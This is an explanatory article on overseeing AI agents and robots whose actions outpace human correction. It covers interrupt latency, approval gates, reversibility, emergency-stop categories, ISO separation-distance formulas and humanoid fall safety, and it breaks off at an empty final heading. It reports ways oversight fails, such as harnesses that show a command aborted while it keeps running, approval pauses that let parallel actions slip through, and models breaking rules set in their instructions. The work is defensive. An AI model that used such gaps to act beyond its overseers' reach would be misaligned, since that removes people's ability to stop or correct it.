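# Overseeing AI systems whose actions take effect before anyone can correct them

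## What changes when an AI system acts instead of replying

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means checking what an AI system does and blocking, stopping or reversing it when something goes wrong. The most familiar form is the turn-based oversight that comes with every chatbot. A language model, which is a program trained to produce text, writes a reply, and a person reads it before deciding whether to use it, ask for a correction or ignore it. A wrong dosage or a faulty line of code has no effect until someone takes the pills or runs the program. Readers do let errors through, but they can take as long as they like to check a reply because it stays on the screen unchanged.

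An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, software or a body, usually many in a row. The model inside it may be the same one that answers in a chatbot, and it still produces text. The difference is the program around the model, called the harness. The model writes a command in an agreed format, such as the name of a tool and a customer's address. The harness runs the command and returns the result as new text, which the model uses to write the next command. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists what an output may now trigger: a database query, an edit to a code repository, a job for another agent, or the movement of a laboratory instrument. All of this can happen without anyone reading the output, so the overseer, meaning the person or automated monitor that can block, stop or reverse the agent's actions, needs another way to intervene.

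An AI agent can take many steps before a person has anything to read. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of work by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. By January 2026, one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. *Held While Waiting* (2026) reports a median of 4.23 seconds for a call to a small Claude model and 0.97 seconds for a call to a web service that stood in for a tool. At that pace, with one call of each kind per step, an agent could take about eight steps in 45 seconds and about 500 in 45 minutes.

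### Continuous, fast and irreversible actions

Turn-based oversight can fail when an action is continuous, because there are no separate decision points at which a person could approve or reject it. It can also fail when an action finishes before a person can react, or when an action is irreversible, so any correction comes too late.

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that a system may explain correctly how to pick up a glass and still be unable to estimate its weight, notice that it is starting to slip or adjust the grip. A person can check the explanation sentence by sentence, but gripping the glass involves a series of small corrections to a process that runs continuously. A correct estimate may be useless if it arrives late.

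The three properties often occur together in robots and vehicles, but they can occur separately. A program that turns down the heating in an office block acts continuously but slowly, and the caretaker can turn the heating back up. A coding agent can overwrite a hundred files in a second, but someone can restore them the next morning if the team keeps every earlier version. A letter of dismissal may take an afternoon to draft, print and post, which leaves time to object, but the sender cannot take it back once the employee has read it.

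Each property also weakens a different kind of check. A person can approve every action in advance only if the actions are separate, interrupt the agent only if there is time, and repair the effects afterwards only if they are still repairable. Deciding how to supervise an agent therefore requires knowing which of these properties its actions have, not just that it acts autonomously.

### How long a stop takes

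The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) of machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete. He gave the example of a driver whose car may hit a wall before the driver can react.

Interrupt latency is the time from the start of a faulty action until the agent has stopped. It consists of the time taken to detect the fault, decide what to do, transmit the stop command and halt the agent.

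Detecting a problem is often the slowest step in correcting it. Wiener compared the overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about their position. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner fails because the information comes too late, not because the machine is too fast for a human being. Watching more closely helps less than one might hope because, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes, people lose vigilance when they monitor a process that rarely needs them.

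After an alarm, an operator still needs time to decide what to do. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Wiener remarked that if the boy had had to search his master's books for the right spell, he might have drowned before finding it. An operator who has to look up which credentials to revoke might likewise act too late.

Transmission takes longer over a network than within a single computer. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) tested language models that direct a humanoid robot from the cloud. When the robot's camera disconnected, they gave the model 500 milliseconds to stop sending all movement commands, which allowed for the round trip to the server. A simple monitoring program running locally would need almost no time.

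An action can continue long after the screen shows that it has stopped, and the delay that matters lasts until its effects end. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which a user pressed the interrupt key during a 30-second command. In all three trials, the harness immediately reported that the command had aborted before completion, but the command kept running and finished its effect, and the program exited about 30 seconds later with the code for success.

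Against these four parts stands the time to harm, which runs from the start of the faulty action until nobody can prevent or undo its effect any more. Interruption prevents the harm only if

detecting + deciding + transmitting + halting < time to harm.

Car makers work with nearly the same inequality. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, the time to detect a fault plus the time to react to it must be less than the time from the fault to the hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) adds that the delays grow when a function is spread over many components. The standard's reaction time covers everything between detection and a safe condition. This simplification is sensible when a circuit makes the decision, but when a person has to think, the time to decide should be counted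 separately. The standard's interval also ends with the hazardous event, whereas the time to harm may extend past the event if somebody can still undo it, as with a deleted file that is still in the recycle bin.

In an invented example, an agent emails the wrong price list to customers, one every 2 seconds, starting at second 0. The overseer needs 20 seconds to notice and 5 to decide. The stop command arrives practically at once, and the agent takes 3 seconds to halt. The interrupt latency is therefore 20 + 5 + 0 + 3 = 28 seconds, by which time the agent has sent 14 emails. The time to harm for each was zero, because nobody can call back a sent email. Stopping the agent still spares the remaining customers. An instant halt would only reduce the number of emails sent to 13, while noticing after 10 seconds instead of 20 would reduce it to nine.

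Now suppose the mail system holds each email for 30 seconds before sending it. This raises the time to harm from 0 to 30 seconds. The overseer's stop still takes effect at second 28, but the first email would not leave until second 30, so the overseer can cancel all 14 emails.

Gmail, Google's email service, offers this device as its Undo Send button. Users have 5 seconds to cancel a message by default and can choose 10, 20 or 30 instead (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). The button works by delaying the message, and Gmail cannot recall it once it has been sent (University of Alaska, *Undo Send in Gmail*). In the example, a 5-second hold would prevent two of the 14 emails from going out, and a 20-second hold would prevent ten. Even a 30-second hold works only if the stop command cancels the waiting emails. If the command ends the agent but leaves the outbox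 alone, all of them go out, from second 30 onwards.

### Four places for a check

An overseer can set limits beforehand, place a gate before each action, interrupt an action while it runs, or reverse it afterwards.

**Limits set beforehand** work without anyone watching. In the example, a cap of five emails a minute would have let the agent send five wrong price lists instead of 14. If the overseer had taken three minutes to stop it, the agent would have sent 15 instead of 90. Bajrami and colleagues set such limits for their robot, which could move at no more than 30% of its maximum speed when a person was closer than 1 metre and could not move at all when a person was within half a metre. A speed limit also lengthens the time before harm occurs. Engineers of industrial robots use the same relation between speed, time and distance to calculate a protective distance from stopping time.

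A limit works best when something other than the model enforces it. In the robot tests, the rules were part of the model's instructions, and the model had to apply them itself. Bajrami and colleagues found that in text-only sessions of 100 commands, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at or near zero violations, while GPT-4o-mini committed up to 13 in a session. These models are small and no longer recent, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting problem is that some limits are hard to write as numbers. A sensor can measure half a metre, but no single reading corresponds to "do not hand over the tool blade-first", and the researchers think a model's judgement is useful for such rules.

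**A gate before each action** is the closest equivalent to reading a chatbot's reply. An action gate is a check, made by a person, a rule or another model, that an action must pass before it runs. The timing condition does not apply, because the action does not begin while the overseer is deciding. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the gate to the stakes: a record and a later check may be enough for harmless navigation, while payments, deletions and messages to outsiders generally call for a preview or explicit approval. What the overseer sees also matters. Zhu and Cai observe that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one command, while someone shown every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. They also observe that people get used to approval prompts and click through them.

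Pausing an agent for human approval does not always stop all of its actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build agents. Five of them can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, when an agent started two actions in the same step and only one required approval, the pause held that one while the other took effect before the person had decided. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs in trials with live models. It did not happen on ordinary customer-service tasks, because the models changed records one at a time. Khan fixed the problem with a separate program that every action must pass through on its way out of the agent, which added about a millisecond per change.

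It is debatable how much else an agent should stop doing while one of its actions awaits approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends suspending only the actions that need the pending action's output, because approval gates that freeze everything tempt companies to use fewer of them. That concern is fair, but one action can depend on another without using its output. For example, an agent might ask for approval to cancel a customer's contract and send the customer a farewell message while it waits. The message doesn't need any output from the cancellation, but it makes no sense if the cancellation is refused.

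The timing condition applies in full to **interruption during an action**. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, and it may well be. But without manual approval, the agent doesn't wait for users before acting, so they have to notice a problem in time to stop it. Where people are too slow, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests giving some automated monitors permission to stop agents, along with a procedure for resuming safely after a false alarm.

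Stopping a system in time helps little if the system is dangerous once stopped. A safe state is a condition in which a system can be left without causing further harm. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) gives two examples from partly automated cars, a successful handover to the driver and a halt in a safe location, and notes that some systems have no safe state and must keep operating despite a fault. The term describes the thing under control, not the computer that controls it, a distinction that *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) takes from the literature on real-time systems. Switching off a computer that controls a car at motorway speed, for example, does not make the car safe. Similarly, a software agent that halts after taking money from one account and before paying it into another leaves the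 money in neither account.

Actions differ in how far they can be reversed afterwards. A reversible action, such as editing a file that has a saved earlier version, can be undone exactly. A compensable action leaves a trace that can't be removed, but someone can make up for it with some expense or effort, for example by giving a refund. An irreversible action can't be undone or compensated for without unacceptable expense or effort, if at all. Later work on software agents defines finer and more formal classes.

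Database researchers have long made this distinction. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) separates actions that a system can undo from "real actions", which it cannot, and gives cash dispensers and aeroplane wings as examples. Gray wrote that if an employer has underpaid someone, the remedy is a second payment, called a compensating transaction, while the first stays in the books. In an interview with the magazine Dr. Dobb's, he added the examples of a hole drilled in metal, a fired missile and a dollar bill handed to someone, who can only be asked to give it back. The consequences that need compensation evidently range from a lost dollar to a fired missile, and people have to judge which are acceptable because a database cannot.

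Rollback, or returning a system to a recorded earlier state, can undo only some of what agents do. *Physical AI* notes that a simulation can restart from a saved state, while physical systems generally have no exact and inexpensive reset. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the agent's surroundings responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reverting its effects. An overseer can prepare by steering the agent towards drafts, trial runs and recycle bins. Zhu and Cai describe the exchange as "notification rather than control" if the agent asks only after an irreversible act.

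Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because a Claude model classified each action without seeing the whole task. At that rate, an agent that takes an action every five seconds would average one irreversible action about every ten minutes.

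## The industrial robot arm: how stopping time becomes a safety distance

An industrial robot arm is a chain of motorised joints on a fixed base that welds, lifts or tightens screws. Engineers know how long a given arm takes to stop and assume a walking speed for people, so they can convert the timing condition from the previous section into a distance on the factory floor. If the arm begins to stop while a person is at least that far away, it comes to rest before the two can meet.

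### The emergency stop and the stop categories

An emergency stop is a control, separate from the normal operating controls, that a person uses to halt a machine. On a robot arm it is usually a red button. Pressing it opens a safety circuit, which stops the arm regardless of what the program planning its movements is doing. This is an external stop, meaning that it acts from outside the controlling software and does not depend on it. It would work the same way on an arm that took its commands from a language model.

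Current flows through the circuit during normal operation, and the arm stops when the current ceases. A severed cable therefore stops the arm, just as pressing the button does. If the button had to send a signal instead, a severed cable would disable it without anyone noticing. Designers normally use two such channels in case a contact sticks in one. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) describes the same wiring in AIRSKIN, a cover of air-filled pads for robot arms. The pads act as switches that open the circuit on two safety channels. The arm stops if a touch raises the pressure in a pad or a tear lowers it.

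An international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways of stopping:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its planned path.
- Category 1 leaves the power on so that the motors can help to brake the arm, and cuts it once the arm stands still.
- Category 2 brakes the arm under control and leaves the power on, while a safety system checks that the arm stays where it is.

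Category 0 suits a fault in the control system because it doesn't depend on that system. However, AIRSKIN's manufacturer advises against using it with the cover because frequent category 0 stops could damage the robot. Category 2 lets the arm resume quickly, which is convenient if people often walk past. The UR10e, a widely used arm from Universal Robots, has a category 1 emergency stop and a category 2 "safeguard stop" that sensors can be connected to.

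### How the category changes the force of a collision

Svarny and colleagues drove three robot arms into a force gauge padded to imitate the back of a hand, and took 2,250 measurements. In most of the tests the gauge could not move away, as when an arm traps a hand against a table. With a cover that triggered the UR10e's emergency stop, the peak force was on average 56% lower than without a cover. When the cover triggered the safeguard stop instead, the peak force was only 10% lower. The robot reacted about equally fast in both cases, so the difference came from how it braked.

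On a second arm, the KUKA LBR iiwa, the cover reduced the peak force by 67% when it triggered a category 0 stop and by 34% when it triggered a category 1 stop. Padding explains part of this, since the cover reduced the force by 26% even when it triggered no stop. The figures also depend on the arm's own collision detection, which triggered a category 1 stop in these tests. When the collision detection triggered a category 0 stop instead, the reductions were 40% and 35%, so the type of stop the cover triggered made little difference.

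A harder stop was not always better. On the heaviest arm, a KUKA Cybertech of about 255 kg, a category 2 stop produced lower forces than a category 1 stop at one test position when the speed exceeded 0.3 m/s, although this result is based on very few measurements. The UR10e's emergency stop also left the arm pressing against the gauge, whereas the arm generally bounced back after a safeguard stop. The UR10e's remaining force was below 140 newtons, the limit for lasting pressure on the back of the hand, but the iiwa exceeded that limit even with padding.

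When the gauge was free to slide away, the cover reduced the peak force on the UR10e by about 40%, whether or not it triggered a stop. Such a blow is very short, and the padding seems to account for the whole reduction. A stop that begins on contact can prevent someone from being crushed, but it comes too late to soften the first impact.

### Why the button is only a supplement

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, classes the button as a complementary protective measure. A designer adds it to guards and automatic stops and may not use it in their place, because a machine keeps moving while someone reacts and while it brakes. Suppose a colleague needs one second to notice that a robot arm is heading for someone and to hit the button. An arm moving at 1 m/s that takes 0.43 seconds to brake travels about 1.2 metres before it stops. The person in danger may also be alone,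 or may have the hand nearest the button trapped under the arm.

The emergency stop button is still useful for problems that no sensor was designed to detect, such as a workpiece coming loose or smoke from a motor. For foreseeable dangers, the standards rely on devices that work without anyone watching, such as fences, gates that stop the arm when they open, and light curtains, which are rows of beams that stop the arm when something interrupts them. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which covers complete robot installations, therefore has separate clauses for the emergency stop and for the protective stop that gates and light curtains trigger.

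Some installations have no fence. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes one in which a laser scanner watches two areas of the floor around the arm. When a person enters the outer area, the warning field, the arm slows down in proportion to how close they come. It stops when they reach the edge of the inner area, the protective field. This method, called speed and separation monitoring, requires working out how large the inner area has to be.

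### The protective separation distance

The answer is a sum of six lengths:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The protective separation distance, S_p, is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) describes it using two times. The reaction time, T_r, is the time before the arm starts to brake, and the stopping time, T_s, is the time from then until it stands still.

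- S_h is the distance the person covers during both times. Unless sensors measure the person's speed, the calculation assumes 1.6 m/s, so S_h = 1.6 × (T_r + T_s).
- S_r is the distance the robot covers during the reaction time, which is its speed multiplied by T_r.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, or how far a part of the body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. For a light curtain, C = 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is its detection capability in millimetres. A curtain with a d of 30 mm adds 128 mm.
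- Z_d is the uncertainty in the measured position of the person.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the position of the robot.

In the terms of the previous section, T_r covers detecting, deciding and transmitting, and T_s covers halting. The formula assumes that the person and the robot move straight towards each other and that the person never hesitates.

The formula for the separation distance first appeared in clause 5.5.4 of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that supplemented ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbed most of the specification. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the two editions. The formula is now in Annex L of part 2, which is normative, so an installation must satisfy it to comply. Many engineers and researchers still cite the formula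 under its old number.

The revision also dropped the term "collaborative robot". ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the standard about the robot itself, explains that only an application can be collaborative. The distinction matters in practice because the same arm may be harmless when carrying a box of paper tissues but dangerous when carrying a hot metal bolt.

### Two worked examples

Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, calculated the safety distance for a KUKA LBR iiwa moving at up to 1 m/s. The arm took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. In those 0.53 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.85 metres. The arm moves 0.10 metres before it starts to brake and 0.22 metres while braking, if its average speed during braking is half its top speed. They set C to zero because nobody could enter the area undetected, and accounted for Z_d separately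 with a margin around each body part. Z_r was 0.1 millimetres. The total is 1.17 metres, almost three quarters of which comes from the person's walking.

The distance applies to every moving part of the arm. If a sensor measures only the person's distance from the robot's base, the required distance must also include the arm's 0.8-metre reach, which brings it to 1.97 metres. With the arm slowed to 0.42 m/s, the researchers needed only 0.60 metres.

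*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of sensors that detect nearby objects, gives a much smaller figure. For a UR10e moving at 5 m/s, it assumes a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 50 millimetres. The person covers 0.166 metres before the arm stops, and the arm covers 0.020 metres before braking and 0.050 metres while braking. Z_r adds 0.05 millimetres. The sum is 0.236 metres, leaving out C and Z_d, which depend on the sensor.

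This second result is too optimistic to use in designing a workplace, because its inputs are settings rather than measurements and are inconsistent with each other. An arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to a standstill in 100 milliseconds travels 250 millimetres, not 50. According to the 2022 collision study, the UR10e's least restrictive safety preset allows a speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 1 second and a stopping distance of 2 metres. With those limits, the formula gives a safety distance of about 3.6 metres. The second most restrictive preset allows 0.75 m/s, 300 milliseconds and 0.3 metres, which gives a safety distance of about 0.8 metres.

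The example still shows how a delay increases the required distance. Suppose a camera system needs an extra 200 milliseconds to recognise a person. During that time the person walks 0.32 metres and the arm, which has not yet begun to brake, moves 1 metre. The required distance grows by 1.32 metres, from 0.236 to about 1.56 metres. Each second of delay adds the distance that the person and the arm together cover in a second, so slow perception adds less distance when the arm is slow. In the iiwa example, the same 200 milliseconds would add 0.52 metres.

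Even small delays are easy to underestimate. In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022) calculated a safety distance of about 0.8 metres for a small UR3 arm, using an average reaction time of 28.3 milliseconds. In later tests, the average was 35.6 milliseconds with one person in view and 53.5 with two, because the software had more to compute. At the speeds they assumed, the distance is about 5 centimetres too short when two people are in view. A safety distance should be based on the longest delay, which is bound to be longer than either average.

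### What cameras gain and lose

Large safety distances take up floor space, and an arm that stops whenever someone comes near does little work. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated a UR10e arm for 15,000 seconds while a recorded person moved around it. With conventional speed and separation monitoring, the arm completed 41 rounds of its task. With a controller that predicted how close the person would come and could steer the arm aside, it completed 994, although it strayed from its planned path. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that laser scanners also cause needless stops because they cannot distinguish a person from a driverless cart.

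A neural network can recognise people and individual body parts in camera images. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) tested four such methods with an iiwa robot arm that tightened screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it. When the person came too close, the arm kept moving but slowed to a speed at which a collision would stay within the force and pressure limits, for example 0.1 m/s near a hand.

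To measure the delay, they had the robot flash a light bulb in view of the camera and timed how long the arm took to slow down. They took the longest delay in five minutes of testing and multiplied it by 1.6 m/s. To measure errors, they compared the positions each method computed with those of markers on the person's body.

| What the method finds | Longest delay | Distance a person walks | Error in depth | Average time per round |
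|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joints of the body | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| A box around the person | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the whole body | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.6 s |
| Outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner, for comparison | not given | not given | not given | 27.0 s |

The most accurate method was also the slowest. Its delay alone requires 1.30 metres of separation, more than the total in the first worked example. The arm still finished a round about 15% faster with this method than with the laser scanner, probably because the method located people more precisely and kept the arm at full speed for longer. Beyond 5 metres from the camera, errors could exceed half a metre, and the method that draws a box around the person failed to detect people in certain poses.

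The distances in the table may also be too short. Bricher and Müller counted the arm's own movement for only 3 milliseconds, the time needed to read its joint positions, which adds 5 millimetres. In the worked examples, the arm's movement counts for the entire reaction time. An arm approaching at 1.6 m/s could add up to another 1.30 metres during the longest delay. Bricher and Müller describe their work, which involved one person and one task, as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

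The formula accounts for delay and inaccuracy, but not for a person whom the camera misses altogether. In tests by Amaya-Mejía and colleagues, the system recognised 91.5% of the cases in which someone was in the zone where the arm had to stop. Extra distance cannot make up for the other 8.5% if the misses last long enough. For all but the smallest and slowest robots, the 2025 standard requires safety functions of "performance level d", which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That figure and the share of missed cases measure different things, but they suggest how much a neural network must improve before it can replace a laser scanner as the only safeguard.

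### Why the method works for robot arms

The calculation works only because sensors can measure distance and speed, and a moving arm is dangerous mainly because it can hit or crush someone. It also assumes that people walk at 1.6 m/s, which a running child would exceed. The assumption is reasonable because the standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults.

The stopping behaviour must also be known in advance. Hartmann and colleagues report that manufacturers have to measure stopping times and distances at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and extension, unless the robot has a built-in function that limits its stopping time or distance. These measurements remain valid because an arm on a fixed base brakes in much the same way every time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cannot assume this of a walking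 robot, whose stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride. The paper therefore calculates only a bound on the distance, based on the longest stop observed.

Finally, the arm has to be safe once it stands still. Parma and colleagues rely on this. When their controller can find no safe movement, it brakes as hard as possible, which they call the safest response. This is nearly always right for an arm, but a stopped arm can still trap a hand, and a raised arm without power could sink under its own weight. The 2025 standard therefore requires the arm to hold a safe position if the power fails, and has a clause on moving it without drive power. A two-legged robot may have no such position, because it can fall over when the power goes off.

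## The humanoid robot: when cutting the power causes the accident

Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic containers around warehouses, suddenly collapsed during a public demonstration in Chicago. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of its American maker, Agility Robotics, explained why in an interview with Flaig, *'It's a major inflection point for humanity'*. Because of a software bug, the safety system reported an anomaly that did not exist and shut down the electronics that power the motors. Both the robot and its software were prototypes, and Agility fixed the bug a week later.

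Hurst said that when Digit trips while its motors still work, it usually puts its arms out, catches itself and gets up again. In Chicago the shutdown cut power to the arms too, so the robot lost its balance and couldn't break its fall. MIT Technology Review describes what may be the same incident, at a trade fair where Digit fell face first onto a concrete floor and dropped the container it was carrying.

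### What a false alarm costs

The same reaction would have been right for the robot arm in the previous section, because an arm that stops for no reason loses only a few minutes of work. Nothing was wrong with Digit until the safety system intervened.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *H* the harm that a genuine fault would do if the robot carried on, and *F* the harm done by stopping. If a stop always prevents *H*, stopping is better than carrying on only when

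p × H > F, or p > F / H.

If needlessly stopping a robot arm does a thousandth of the harm of the accident the stop is meant to prevent, stopping is worthwhile even when only one alarm in 500 is genuine. If a walking robot's fall does a fifth of the harm of that accident, stopping the robot is worthwhile only when more than one alarm in five is genuine. These numbers are invented, and nobody can precisely measure the probability that an alarm is genuine for a new machine.

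A designer could make the safety system less sensitive, but it would then miss more real faults. Reducing *F* is usually better, because a gentler stop does less damage whether or not the alarm is real.

### Why a walking robot falls without power

A robot on two feet has to keep correcting its posture with its motors, even when it appears to be standing still. Its joints can fold, and it has a much smaller area to stand on than a table, which stays up without power because its legs are rigid and its centre of mass lies above the area between them. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* uses the term "actively controlled stability" for robots that need active control to remain balanced and could become unstable without power.

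How quickly the corrections have to come follows from the physics of a pole balanced on one end. If its centre of mass starts a small distance x₀ to one side of its foot, the distance after t seconds is approximately

x(t) = x₀ × cosh(t / τ), where τ = √(h / g).

Here h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, τ is about 0.3 seconds. An uncorrected offset of 2 centimetres then grows to about 5 centimetres in half a second and 27 centimetres in a second, which puts the centre of mass well beyond the toes.

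A category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, ends the corrections that keep the robot balanced. If the joints go slack, the legs fold and the body can drop 0.9 metres in as little as 0.43 seconds. If brakes lock the joints instead, a robot in mid-stride will probably tip over. A stiff robot 1.8 metres tall could hit anything within about 1.8 metres of its feet, or further away if its arms are stretched out. The energy of a fall also increases with the robot's weight. MIT Technology Review gives Digit's weight as 65 kg, while the fifth generation weighs 129 kg according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), so a fall from the same height would release about twice as much energy.

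A humanoid therefore cannot safely shut down while standing. It can first reach a safe position by sitting, kneeling or getting down on all fours, but it needs power and working software to do so. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International told MIT Technology Review that this is why the red button on traditional robots, which simply cuts the power, does not suit a humanoid.

### Agility's successive designs

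According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the only functional safety measure up to the third generation of Digit was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over when communication with the controller failed.

Stopping whenever a cable breaks is safe for a robot arm, but Digit has to balance, so when the external controller applied this rule, a lost connection caused a new accident. Ignoring lost connections would not have solved the problem either, because nobody could then have stopped the robot from outside while the connection was down.

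Agility's next design added an onboard safety controller. This small industrial computer is separate from the main control system and can step in if that system has a bug or makes a bad decision. The company also gave Digit a category 1 stop. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that in this kind of stop, the motors keep their power until the robot has come to a gentle stop without falling. Digit makes the same controlled stop if it loses communication. The customer's staff can also intervene with a control pendant.

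Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review that the robot has a set time to try to reach a safe state. It might drop whatever it is carrying and go down on all fours before switching off. A category 1 stop leaves the motors powered when the software controlling them may be faulty, so without a time limit, a robot that failed to complete the stop could keep moving. If the fault is in the balancing, the robot may fall whichever stop it uses.

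A gentle stop also takes longer, and people keep walking in the meantime. If a robot needed two seconds to kneel (an assumed figure, not a measurement of Digit), someone approaching at the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 metres. That alone is almost three times the total safety distance of 1.17 metres in the previous section's first worked example.

Agility concluded that these measures could not guarantee the safety of people nearby. It kept its robots in workcells, areas enclosed by physical barriers.

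### Predicting a fall and falling better

Researchers have tried both to gain time before a fall and to reduce the damage it does. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of 121 studies, describes an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues that uses data on the robot's own state to predict a loss of stability more than one second ahead. That is more than twice the 0.43 seconds of a free drop and may give the robot time to take a corrective step or lower its body. It is hardly enough for people to clear the area, since a person who reacted instantly and walked at 1.6 m/s would cover 1.6 metres in that second, less than the length of a toppling robot.

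Predicting falls also brings back the problem of false alarms. A program that checks the robot's balance ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly predicted a fall in only 0.01% of them, it would raise between three and four false alarms an hour. That might be acceptable if the robot responds by taking an extra step, but not if it responds by deliberately dropping to the ground.

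Cai and colleagues built a library of "self-protective" movements for falls that the robot can no longer prevent. The robot chooses one based on its current state so that it lands in the safest available posture. This should limit damage to the robot, but it could still land on a bystander. The review also describes work by Ding and colleagues, who trained a robot to stop quickly without falling as part of learning to move. This seems more promising for human safety because it makes the stop itself less dangerous.

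A humanoid must also distinguish a dangerous collision from the contact its job requires. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said in a talk reported by Tech Briefs (2025) that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, whereas humanoids are valuable because they touch things. The review cites a method that classifies physical contacts in under 20 milliseconds with 99.6% accuracy. Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at one warehouse, which means at least 200,000 deliberate contacts if it picks up and puts down each one. With a 0.4% error rate, the method would misclassify about 800 of those 200,000 contacts. The method was not tested on that job, so this estimate only indicates the scale of the problem.

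### A standard in preparation

ISO 10218 does not settle how a balancing robot should stop. A study group of the IEEE, an international association of engineers, spent 18 months looking for such gaps and published its findings as *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025). In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a set of slides on the group's work, Prather ranks stability as the top safety concern and states that no current standard fully covers the risks of dynamic balance. The group proposed that bodies such as ASTM and the IEEE define how to measure stability, and that ISO and its American counterpart ANSI specify how a robot should behave when it becomes unstable or a person does something unexpected.

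ISO has begun its share of the work with ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that balance actively, whether on two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it excludes homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely, and dangerous loads such as molten metal. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a separate part 2 will cover its integration into a workplace.

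By June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, an early stage. Once the committee agrees, at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve a draft international standard, and then the final draft in a second vote (ISO, 2026). *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, reports a three-year schedule that began in July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028. The German standards institute DIN also lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the standard in Europe.

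Federico Vicentini of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, who chairs the ISO working group, told MIT Technology Review that the group wants to standardise the goal and leave the method to the designer. This makes sense while companies are still trying different ways of stopping. It also makes the tests more important, because a rule requiring a "safe" stop is of little use unless inspectors can measure whether a robot achieves one. Robot makers, including Agility, are helping to write the rules for their own products. They know the machines best, but they also have an interest in requirements they can meet.

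### Whether Digit now works outside barriers

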